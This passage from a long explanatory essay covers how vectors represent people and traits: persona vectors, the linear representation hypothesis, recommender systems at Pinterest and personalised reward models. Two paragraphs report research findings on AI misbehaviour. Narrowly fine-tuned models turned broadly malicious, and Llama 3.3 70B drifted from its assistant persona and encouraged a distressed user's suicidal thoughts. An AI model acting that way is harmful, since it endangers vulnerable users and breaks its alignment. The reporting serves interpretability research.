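Storing several vectors for each text helps with both problems. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved that for some ranking tasks a single vector must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while a set of vectors stays manageable. In Wikum and colleagues' tests, a model with one vector for each piece of text found 99.8 per cent of the correct people for new LIMIT questions. The single averaged vector for Ruth's film account favoured an unwatched family adventure. If the account instead has one vector for each taste, and each title is scored by the better match, the war film and the cartoon get 1 and the family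 adventure gets 0.71.

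## The view that models learn real traits and values as directions

Steck and colleagues showed, by stretching vectors, that the similarity between two vectors can be an accident of training. Many interpretability researchers still think that some directions represent real traits or values that models have learned. Their case is strongest when a direction matches a measurement made without the model, and when adding the direction to the model's activations changes its behaviour in the expected way.

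*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that the relations among personality-trait vectors in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct matched the structure of millions of human ratings. The researchers built each trait's vector separately from contrasting behaviour and supplied no information about how the traits relate to one another. The two main axes among the vectors were the social and intellectual dimensions that psychologists have long found in people's impressions of each other.

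The angles between trait vectors, such as those for "warm" and "sociable", matched human judgements of personality. The analyst doesn't choose these angles, so the match is better evidence than the existence of a vector for "warm", since subtracting one average from another always produces some vector. But the model learned from text that people wrote, so if people share a mistaken idea of which traits go together, the model will have learned the mistake too.

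### The strong form and the weak form

The view that models learn traits and values as directions is a specific case of the linear representation hypothesis. As Elhage and colleagues formulated it in 2022, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's present popularity to that formulation, and counts 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. It also adopts Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong form, in which all the features that networks use are linear directions, and a weak form, in which some are.

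If the strong form is right, an activation h is roughly a sum of directions φ, each multiplied by a strength α:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) use the word "Paris" as an example in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*. Its activation might combine directions for France, capital cities and art, but probably not one for baseball. If the France direction is (1, 0), the capital cities direction is (0, 1) and the activation is (3, 2), then the dot product of the activation with the France direction is 3, which measures how strongly France is present. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises that to 4. Real models have far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can only be nearly perpendicular, and each measurement picks up a little of the other concepts.

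### Why training might produce directions

One explanation starts from how a model's layers pass on information. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. A unit in the next layer computes the dot product of that activation and its own weights, which means it multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. It then adds a constant and, in the simplest design, outputs zero if the total is negative.

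Suppose a unit with weights (0, 1) must respond to harsh language. If an earlier layer adds (0, 2) to the activation whenever a text is harsh, the unit's total rises by 2 whatever the text is about. If the layer instead added (0, 2) for harsh reviews and (0, −2) for harsh letters, the unit would respond to the reviews but not the letters, and the model would need a second unit. Training adjusts both layers to reduce prediction errors, so it favours an arrangement that lets one unit work for all texts. Similarly, the model's last step scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token.

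This makes directions easy for a model to use, but it doesn't have to use them, since several units together can pick out a ring or a curve. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, the formal proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

A second explanation starts from the text. The dot products of word2vec approximate a table of how often words occur together compared with chance. In Levy and Goldberg's original result the table holds the logarithm of that ratio, minus a constant, and logarithms turn ratios into differences. For a neighbouring word c,

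(king − queen)·c ≈ log [ P(c near "king") / P(c near "queen") ]

where P is the share of a word's neighbours that are c. The constant and the overall frequency of c cancel out. Suppose "he" makes up eight times as large a share of the neighbours of "king" as of "queen", "beard" four times as large a share, and "crown" the same share. With logarithms to base 2, the difference vector has dot products of 3, 2 and 0 with these words. If "man" and "woman" show the same three ratios, man − woman has the same three dot products. Once the ratios agree for enough neighbours to cover every dimension, the two differences have to be the same vector.

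A gender direction can therefore arise without anyone labelling words as male or female, as long as swapping a male word for a female one changes the surrounding text in a consistent way. These changes are less consistent in real text ("queen" also appears near "bee", for example), which is one reason the parallelograms in the previous section were often only approximate.

Some evidence from large models supports the second explanation. Merullo and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found linear relations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals. They found none for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. It is still unclear whether frequency is the cause.

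### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. They used the method already described for the altruism vector, prompting the model to display a trait or to suppress it. They extracted vectors from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for seven traits: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (making things up), optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour (Beckmann and Butlin, *Where is the Mind?*, 2026).

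The same vector can monitor a trait as well as steer it. *Persona Vectors in Games* monitors a trait by taking the dot product of the vector and the average activation of a response. In the invented example from the first section, the altruistic average was (2, 3), the selfish average was (1, 1), and the vector was their difference, (1, 2). The averages score 8 and 3, so a new response that scores 7 looks fairly altruistic. *PERSONA* (2026) tested steering with a standard questionnaire for the "Big Five" personality traits. Scores rose almost in proportion to the amount of vector added, except for "dependable", where the effect levelled off. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness.

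An accidental discovery is a harder test of this view, because nobody designed the vectors for it. Betley was training a model to write insecure code when he happened to ask it about its alignment, and it answered that it was misaligned. Models trained on such narrow tasks can start to behave maliciously in general. Beckmann and Butlin describe a model that was trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and that later named Hitler as a dinner guest. Chen's group showed that persona vectors predict and control these personality shifts. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on file deletion can't plausibly have taught the model whom to invite to dinner. The training must have moved the model along a direction that was already there.

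Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when such directions form in OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish copies saved at many points in training. Early copies don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them descriptions of a character, such as "Alex operates with intent to cause harm", and let them continue the story. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, though that is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, and they could steer the finished chat model. Among the traits tested, evil reached its full effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. These results suggest that the directions come from the text a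 model learns to predict, and that the later training into an assistant mostly changes how strongly the model expresses them.

The largest map so far is in *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, generated 1,200 responses for each role, and averaged the activations for each role into a vector. They then looked for the perpendicular directions along which the roles differ most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles close to the models' normal manner, such as evaluator and consultant. It ordered the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Repeating the analysis with 240 traits gave a similar main direction, from flippant and bitter to calm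 and methodical.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim to be someone else. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from that end without steering and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting its activations to the normal range along the axis reduced the harm.

The directions other than the main axis are less consistent across models. The third direction in Gemma was nearly perpendicular to the third in the other two models, and the second also differed. Lu and colleagues found almost identical directions in Gemma before and after its assistant training, but they ran the assistant version's responses through both versions, which probably made the results more alike. A language model also helped write the list of roles, and a different list could give different axes. The main axis looks like a real feature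 of these models, but the others might partly reflect the list.

### Word vectors as maps of culture

Sociologists had already compared directions with survey answers. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) built a gender direction by averaging differences such as man − woman and he − she, and built class and race directions the same way. The cosine between a word's vector and the gender direction measures how masculine or feminine the word's associations are. To check the results, they asked 398 Americans to rate 59 words, including foods, sports, jobs and first names, from 0 to 100 on gender, class and race scales.

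| Text behind the word vectors | Correlation with survey, gender | Correlation with survey, race |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Web pages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Google Books | 0.78 | 0.17 |

For class, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.60. The same method measures gender associations well in all four collections but is nearly useless for measuring racial associations in Google Books. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that technical books carry few racial associations. They had also converted the Google Books text to lower case, which left four word pairs for race instead of six.

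Even the gender direction explains only 0.57 per cent of the variation among the Google News vectors, compared with 0.33 per cent for an average direction in the 300-dimensional space. It predicts survey answers well, but someone looking only for the directions along which words vary most would not have found it.

Word vectors sometimes match facts about society and sometimes match people's beliefs. Arseniev-Koehler reports a finding by Nikhil Garg and colleagues that the gender associations of occupations in word vectors correlate at about 0.9 with the share of women in those jobs in the American census. The vector for "techno", however, matches what the public associates with the music rather than its history. Kozlowski and colleagues found it towards the white end of the race direction, where their survey respondents also placed techno, although Black musicians in Detroit helped to create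 the music in the 1980s.

The literary scholar Ted Underwood thinks this is the right thing for a model to capture. In *Mapping the latent spaces of culture* (2021), he replied to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", in which Bender and colleagues argued that language models have no access to meaning because they have no intention to communicate. Underwood answered that historians routinely find meaning in things without a single author or purpose, such as genres, nursery rhymes and ruins. His example from art is the phrase "Unreal Engine", the name of a program for making video games. Adding it to a request for a picture produces a cartoonish style, which comes from the many online pictures with that name in their captions rather than from the dictionary meaning of "unreal".

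Underwood thinks bias in the training text is often a reason to train more models on other texts and compare them. He shares the worry about social harm and points readers to Nick Seaver's sceptical history of the idea that culture is a space. His argument supports treating directions as evidence about groups of writers, but it gives no reason to expect a direction to describe any one person, since even a perfect map of this kind would only record associations that many people share.

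### Circles and curves

The best-known counterexample to the strong form is how language models represent the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activations for the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle, as do those for the months. On a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, and adding two days to Saturday would go past the end. On a circle, each day is a turn of about 51 degrees, so adding two days is a turn of about 103. Engels and colleagues altered the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that both models use the circle for this kind of addition.

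"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" counts a feature as truly two-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into two independent features or into two that never occur together. The days of the week, which lie on a circle, meet this definition, but latitude and longitude don't, because they are simply two directions. The circle still lies in a flat plane, so it is consistent with a weaker idea, that an activation is a sum of parts and some parts take up more than one dimension.

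Engels and colleagues also thought that the circle was continuous, with the time of day filling the gaps between days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and found seven separate points. When they moved an activation in an early layer around the circle in equal steps, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Activations from ordinary web text also clustered at the days and left the gaps empty.

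The model represented the time of day mostly along a single direction, almost entirely outside the circle's plane. When the researchers moved activations along the difference between late and early hours, the model's prediction of a train's departure time shifted by one to two hours. Moving the activations around the circle had almost no effect on the prediction. The time-of-day result therefore adds a new example for the weak form alongside the counterexample to the strong form.

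*PersonaManifold* (2026) estimates that persona activations in three models lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions, compared with five in the Big Five model of personality. Professional roles form dense clusters on this surface, while fictional characters are spread across isolated neighbourhoods. On such a surface, the direction that makes a teacher more sarcastic may differ from the one that makes a pirate more sarcastic, and a single straight axis for sarcasm would fit neither exactly.

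Mackey and colleagues tried to measure how much of an activation is straight. A concept represented as a ray from the origin points in the direction in which it grows, while a line from the centre of a circle to a point on it is at right angles to the direction of movement around the circle. They used this difference to split an activation approximately into a straight part and a curved part. In tests on three models, most of the content they could interpret was in the straight part, except in some tasks already known to involve curves.

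### Steering that backfires

Steering vectors move many inputs in the opposite direction to the one intended. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that for some behaviours this happened to almost half of the inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of writing the training prompts. All of them gave vectors that worked on average but moved between 29 and 43 per cent of the samples in the opposite direction, which a researcher who reports only the average effect will miss.

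Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. A steering vector is the average of many differences in activations, one for each pair of examples. If one pair differs by (1, 2) and another by (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with each. Such an average can always be computed, even if the behaviour has no single direction. Steering worked better where the differences pointed in similar directions, and where the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that a straight line is too simple to represent some behaviours.

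Successful steering is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were not built for that purpose. The best of them achieved 68 per cent of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen, although their cosine similarity to it was low. The paper cautions that vectors far apart in angle may still act through the same mechanism. Even so, the result illustrates the problem raised in the previous section, that several directions can produce the same change.

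### One concept at a time

The strong form is false, and the days of the week are a counterexample. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), calls the hypothesis a "useful approximation" that holds in some settings. There is good evidence for this weak form, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers.

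Lee and colleagues want researchers to name one model, one layer, one feature and one set of test data for each claim, and to state whether the model uses the feature to produce its output or a probe can merely read it. Small changes in these details can reverse a result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes that classified them as "my" pieces or "your" pieces reached 99 per cent on the same network. An analyst who had tried only the first description would have concluded that the model did not represent the board as directions.

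Two different features can also have the same name. Researchers have reported a gender direction that turns "king" into "queen", and another that responds to gender bias in sentences about nurses. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. The survey also lists directions for honesty in Llama 2 and for liberal and conservative views in three models. Those results don't show that kindness is a direction in Llama 2, or that honesty is one in a newer model with different training data. Claims about a user's gender or age, or about how a model arranges a whole set of values, also need their own tests.

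## The view that a user vector is only a tool for prediction

Engineers who build recommender systems mostly take no position on whether models learn real traits as directions. They give each person a vector because it helps predict what that person will choose, and they would replace it with anything that predicted better with the same amount of computation. On this view, a user vector is a tool for prediction, not a description of the person. It is a good vector if it predicts choices that the engineers held back from training, using little computation and data.

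Pinterest, where people save pictures and links ("Pins") to themed boards, has changed how it represents people for practical reasons. *PinnerFormer* (2022) uses one vector per person for many programs to share, because a separate vector for every program would have been more complicated to run. The company's engineers accepted that the shared vector might do worse on some tasks. *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (2025) uses several vectors per person to search for Pins, seven for implicit interests and five for explicit ones, and scores them by how often they retrieve a Pin the person had clicked or saved. The engineers treat the number of vectors as a setting, like the number of dimensions, rather than as a claim about how many tastes a person has.

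### From a saved Pin to a new one

*UniPinRec* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Pinterest has deployed for suggestions for boards and for notifications. Suppose Ruth keeps a board about her garden, and last week she saved a picture of a raised bed and clicked on one of a shed. The model receives her history in chronological order. Each entry records the Pin, where in the app she saw it, what she did and when. It represents the Pin as a vector of length 1, which a small network computes from ready-made embeddings.

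A transformer, the kind of layered network behind language models, turns this history into Ruth's user vector. Training raises the dot product between that vector and the vector of the Pin Ruth went on to choose, and lowers it for other Pins, much as word2vec does with neighbouring words. The user vector is therefore a prediction of where her next Pin lies. A fast search program then finds nearly all of the Pins whose vectors have the highest dot products with hers.

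For board suggestions, the search fetches about twice as many Pins as it needs. The same network then estimates the probability that Ruth would click each candidate, save it, hide it and so on. Li and colleagues trained it to do this by hiding some of the recorded actions in people's histories and having it fill them in. They used a marker to distinguish "action unknown" from "no action taken", and got the best results when they hid a fifth of the actions. The candidates with the best combination of probabilities go on to a further ranking program.

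That further program uses a design from *TransAct V2* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025), developed for Pinterest's home page, and departs even further from the idea of one vector per person. It can access roughly ten thousand of Ruth's past actions. For each candidate Pin, it picks out the past Pins whose vectors are most similar to the candidate's, adds her latest actions, and reads only 192 entries in all. It picks out her gardening Pins when the candidate shows a greenhouse and her baking Pins when it shows a birthday cake, so it computes a different summary of Ruth for every Pin it considers.

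Both groups test their models on later behaviour. Xia and colleagues trained theirs on two weeks of activity by 182 million users and tested it on data from a week after the training period ended. Their main measure counts how many of the top three Pins in a batch the person saved. If Ruth saves the Pins ranked first and fourth, the batch scores 1.

Success on this measure carries over only partly to live use. Li and colleagues' model scored 14.7 per cent higher than the existing ranker on held-out saves. In a live test, it raised saves on board suggestions by 0.95 per cent and saves across the site by 0.08 per cent. These gains were small partly because the later ranking program reorders whatever it receives. One of Xia and colleagues' changes predicted saves better on held-out data but had no statistically significant effect on saves in the live test, although people hid 6 per cent fewer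 Pins.

### Who decides what a save is worth

The predicted probabilities don't yet give an order. In Xia and colleagues' system the final score of a Pin is

score = w₁·P(click) + w₂·P(save) + w₃·P(hide) + …

and somebody has to choose the weights. In the invented example below, a click has a weight of 1 and a hide has a weight of −10.

| Pin | P(click) | P(save) | P(hide) | Score if a save counts 2 | Score if a save counts 4 |
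|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Planting plan | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Changing the weight of a save puts the planting plan ahead of the shed, although every prediction about Ruth stays the same.

At Pinterest, the company makes these choices. *TransAct* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the home-page ranker, says engineers adjust how much each type of action counts in training to fit "specific business needs". A Pinterest conference talk (2022) presented a total made up of the estimated benefit to the user plus weighted benefits to creators, merchants and advertisers. According to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, staff still set the weights in the final score largely by hand and apply the same ones to everybody. The paper proposes instead a program that picks weights for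 each request to increase engagement.

In *PinRec*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2025) brought the same kind of choice into the search for candidates. Their model produces one vector for a Pin that Ruth is likely to save and another for a Pin she is likely to click, and engineers decide what share of the candidates each vector retrieves. In a live test, they reserved 20 per cent for other actions and tried five ways of dividing the remaining 80 per cent between saves and clicks. When saves got a larger share, people saved the Pins they saw more often and clicked less often. For their main comparison, they used the division that produced the best results on sessions in which people took at least one action.

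In 2023 Twitter published the weights it gave to predicted engagements when ranking posts. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. A 1 per cent chance of a reply therefore added 0.27 to a post's score, slightly more than the 0.25 added by a 50 per cent chance of a like. The service, now called X, still ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

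The predictive view justifies the probabilities in such a formula, because they can be checked against later behaviour. But it gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

### One reward for people who disagree

Developers of language models face a similar prediction problem. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a program that scores each response. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

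To turn scores into predicted choices, most of them use a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, which depends only on the difference between them. Since each response gets a single number, the rule can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

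Training adjusts the rewards to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^−d), where d is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If the model's reward for A is 1 higher than its reward for B, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B.

Standard reward models pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward to them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49 per cent of people dissatisfied every time, while alternating in proportion to support leaves everyone dissatisfied about half of the time.

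With three or more answers, the pooled reward may not even favour the majority's choice. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove that, with unlimited data and a free choice of reward for each response, this training ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose that 51 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 51 per cent of the time, so its score is 51 per cent. B beats A 49 per cent of the time and always beats C, so its score is 74.5 per cent. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most people rank A first. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. That preference may suit a public service,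 but it leaves out what each person wants.

### Shared features and personal weights

The usual remedy is the film table again, with people as rows and responses as columns. A table with a column for every possible text would be absurd. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, note that vocabularies start at about 32,000 tokens and the texts a model can take in at about 2,048 tokens, which already allows a number of texts with more than 9,000 digits. So instead of learning a separate vector for each response, engineers train a network that computes one from the text. If φ(x, y) is the vector of features for response y to prompt x, and w_u is the vector of weights for user u, then

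r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

This is a low-rank reward model, which means that a few shared features, mixed in different proportions, reproduce every user's row of rewards.

For example, two responses to a prompt about how to tell a landlord that one is moving out might be scored on two features, brevity and warmth. Response A is short and plain, with features (2, 1). Response B is longer and kinder, with features (1, 3). Ruth's weights on these features are (3, 1) and Omar's are (1, 1).

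| | Reward of A | Reward of B | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (3, 1) | 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 | 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 | 73% |
| Omar (1, 1) | 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4 | 27% |

They rank the pair in opposite orders, although both like brevity and warmth. The length of a weight vector also matters. Doubling Ruth's weights to (6, 2) doubles the difference in reward and raises her probability of choosing A to 88 per cent, so a longer vector represents someone who chooses more consistently.

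In LoRe, Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, so the user's reward is a weighted average of the shared ones. This rules out some tastes, such as Petra's, who finds warmth from a machine irritating. Offered two equally brief responses with features (2, 1) and (2, 2), she picks the cooler one nine times out of ten. The difference between the two rewards is her weight for warmth, which would have to be about −2.2 to match her choices. If the weight cannot go below zero, the best fit is zero, which predicts that she picks each response half the time.

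The model could still fit Petra if it had a third shared feature that increases with coldness. Training will produce such a feature only if some people in the data choose as she does, and the feature would use up one of the few dimensions available. The restriction also means that when every shared feature is higher for response A than for response B, LoRe cannot give any user a higher reward for B. PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), allows negative weights, so it can represent Petra's dislike without an extra feature.

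### What a new user has to supply

After learning the shared features, engineers freeze them and fit only the new user's weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression with one unknown per feature, and it doesn't have the many false local optima that make it hard to learn features and weights together.

A single answer is still weak evidence of why the person gave it. If Lena picks A over B for the letter to the landlord, she may like brevity, as Ruth does, or dislike warmth, as Petra does. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call this the problem of preference attribution, and note that often only 5 to 15 comparisons per user are available to solve it.

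Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing the questions. After each answer, their program finds the direction in which the newcomer's weights are most uncertain and has a language model write two responses that differ in that direction. For Lena, the next pair might be equally brief but differ in warmth. The method takes 10 to 20 questions. In tests with language models playing the users, five answers were enough to predict choices better than a reward model shared by everyone. Results conflict on whether personal weights help with real people.

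| Method | Shared by all users | Personal | What a new user gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | A few reward functions | Weights of zero or more that add up to 1 | A few comparisons |
| PAL | A few prototype "ideal points" | Weights of zero or more that add up to 1 | No fixed number; often 5 to 15 comparisons in Ryan and colleagues' setting |
| Reward-feature model | Features learned from many raters | One coefficient for each feature | A few comparisons |
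| PReF | A few reward functions | Weights of either sign | 10 to 20 chosen questions |

Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model has nearly the same structure as LoRe and PReF. PAL (pluralistic alignment) has two versions. Bose and colleagues show that one is a special case of their own formula. The other gives each user an ideal point, which is a mixture of shared prototypes, and ranks responses by how close they are to that point.

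An ideal point can represent a preference for moderation. Prototypes at (3, 0) and (0, 3) with weights of two thirds and one third put the user's ideal at (2, 1). If the first coordinate measures brevity, a response at (4, 1) is too brief for this user. In a dot product with a positive weight for brevity, a briefer response always scores higher, unless one of the shared features measures closeness to some preferred length.

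### How different the users must be

A newcomer can give so few answers only because other people's answers have already fixed the features. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its error on the whole population. For m raters who each judge n pairs, it is roughly proportional to

√((V₁/n + V₂) / m)

where V₁ is how much the error varies between one person's answers and V₂ is how much the average error varies between people. More answers per rater shrink only the first term. With a fixed number of raters, some uncertainty therefore remains however many pairs each of them judges. If V₁ and V₂ are equal and the budget is 10,000 comparisons, 100 raters with 100 pairs each leave a margin about seven times as wide as 10,000 raters with one pair each.

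Even many raters won't help if they are too alike. Suppose everyone in the training data has Omar's weights, (1, 1). Their choices depend only on the sum of brevity and warmth, so a model that wrongly gives response A the features (1, 2) instead of (2, 1) still predicts all their choices perfectly. When Ruth arrives with weights (3, 1), the model computes a reward of 5 for A instead of 7. B still gets 6, so she receives the wrong response. If Ruth had been among the raters, her choices would have exposed the mistake.

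*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives an exact condition for this. If g is the error in a response's features, the data can reveal it only through the average of (w_u · g)² over the users. In the example, g is (−1, 1). Omar contributes (−1 + 1)² = 0 and Ruth contributes (−3 + 1)² = 4, so the average is 2 if half the users are like Ruth and 0 if all are like Omar. For the data to reveal every harmful error, the users' weight vectors must span every direction in which an error could change somebody's best response, meaning that each such direction is a combination of their vectors. An error that never changes which response comes first does no harm, so the users need not differ in ways that would reveal it.

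Kang proves that this much diversity is both sufficient and necessary for the fastest possible learning, measured by the total reward users miss because the system ranks the wrong response first. With this diversity, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate keeps the total below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Without it, the total grows, for every learner in the class Kang considers, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, which doubles between a thousand interactions and a million.

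The proof assumes that each user's best response beats the second best by some minimum margin. It also assumes a fixed, finite set of users, so the theorem does not cover Ruth's late arrival, though her example illustrates the geometry. Kang presents the condition as a way to understand why personalised reward models beat ordinary ones in some studies and not in others. Beyond the proofs, his evidence comes from simulations, and it is still unknown whether too little diversity explains the failures with real users.

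### Coordinates without fixed meanings

Even with perfect data from very different people, the numbers in w_u have no fixed meaning. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that if any invertible matrix transforms the features and its inverse transforms the weights, every predicted reward stays the same. The stretching of one coordinate in Steck and colleagues' argument is a special case of this transformation, which can also mix features.

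Brevity and warmth can be replaced with their sum and their difference. Response A then moves from (2, 1) to (3, 1), and B from (1, 3) to (4, −2). To keep the rewards the same, Ruth's weights change from (3, 1) to (2, 1) and Omar's from (1, 1) to (1, 0). Ruth's rewards are still 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6, and Omar's are still 3 and 4. Omar cares equally about both features in the first version but ignores the difference in the second. No comparison he could make between responses would be evidence for one version over the other, so statisticians say that the axes are not identified.

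Shenfeld and colleagues penalise long user vectors, which stabilises training and fixes the scale. But rotating all the weights and features together changes neither their lengths nor their dot products, so any rotation gives an equally good model. LoRe's rule that weights must be non-negative and add up to 1 excludes many of these alternatives. Still, changing the order of the features and their weights always gives an equivalent model, and other mixtures are possible if no user's weights come close to the extremes. Greater diversity among users doesn't help distinguish the alternatives, because they all predict the same rewards for every user.

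People who hold the predictive view accept this limit, because they need only the reward for each response, which is the same in every version. The names "brevity" and "warmth" were part of an invented example, and a trained model's features are only numbered. If a company told Omar that his second number showed how much he values warmth, it would need separate evidence, such as his own account or a test in which only the warmth of the responses varied.

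## The view that a person is not a feature vector

Several critics argue that a user vector can be a bad way to represent a person even when it predicts what that person will watch or save. Their objections differ, so a reply to one may not answer another. Greene and Shmueli deny that a record of behaviour contains what makes people who they are. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane denies that anyone can predict people precisely, however much data they collect. Others object to fixed categories of identity, or deny that a profile is a picture of a person at all.

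### Behaviour without reasons

Ruth watched a war film to the end because her brother told her to, but the film service recorded only that she had watched it. Greene and Shmueli call this approach behaviourist, after the school of psychology that studied behaviour without referring to beliefs, intentions or goals. They think machine learning goes further than behaviourism, because engineers judge a model by its accuracy and need no theory of what causes the behaviour. Engineers treat unpredictable behaviour as noise and drop measurements that don't improve the predictions.

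Greene and Shmueli ask what should happen to a measurement that is morally important but overlaps with others. Suppose a man watches nothing from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday because he keeps the Sabbath. If the rest of his viewing record already predicts those gaps, a program that compresses the data can discard them with almost no loss of accuracy, even though keeping the Sabbath may be the first thing he would mention about himself.

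The usual reply, that every description omits things, is a good one when the omission doesn't affect how people use the description. Omitting Ruth's reason does matter, even to an engineer who cares only about prediction. If she and her brother stop speaking, she will probably stop watching war films, and no one could predict that from her record.

Greene and Shmueli also object that these systems predict a very narrow range of acts, which makes them look more powerful than they are. They discuss a 2019 experiment by Yeomans and colleagues in which a simple recommender predicted people's ratings of jokes more accurately than their friends and spouses did. The researchers had already done the harder task of choosing, from all the jokes in every language, 12 that would make sense to the participants. The friends and spouses worked with the same 12 jokes, so the comparison was fair, but it doesn't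 show that the program would be better than they are at choosing a joke for somebody's birthday card.

A score also depends on other people's data, as Ruth's position in the film table depended on Omar's ratings. Greene and Shmueli accept this when the other people share her social identity. But engineers define her "community" by whatever cut-off gives the smallest error. Ruth's nearest neighbours might be other households with small sons, whether or not she feels she has anything in common with them. By Greene and Shmueli's definition, that makes her scores less personal, even if they are accurate.

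### Lives as stories

Greene and Shmueli contrast this way of representing people with several philosophers' accounts of the self. Charles Taylor held that people define who they are by their place in a family and a community, and by their moral commitments. Atkins argued that identity gives people their reasons for acting, which makes it a condition of moral agency. Marya Schechtman holds that a person's life has the unity of an unfolding story. She compares it to a sonata, which has properties as a whole that its separate passages may lack.

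A defect of plain averages is that they ignore the order of a person's purchases. A man who bought wine every week for five years and then bought books about giving up drink gets the same averaged vector as a man who bought the books first and the wine afterwards. Models that read a history in order, such as Pinterest's, can give the two men different vectors. But no purchase history contains the first man's own view of what happened, such as whether he regards himself as a recovering alcoholic or bought the books for his sister.

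Greene and Shmueli propose six criteria for how personal a score is. Half of them need answers from the person.

| Criterion | Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | How much of the input counts as personal data in law? | The company and its lawyers |
| Uniqueness | How many other users have the same inputs or the same score? | The company |
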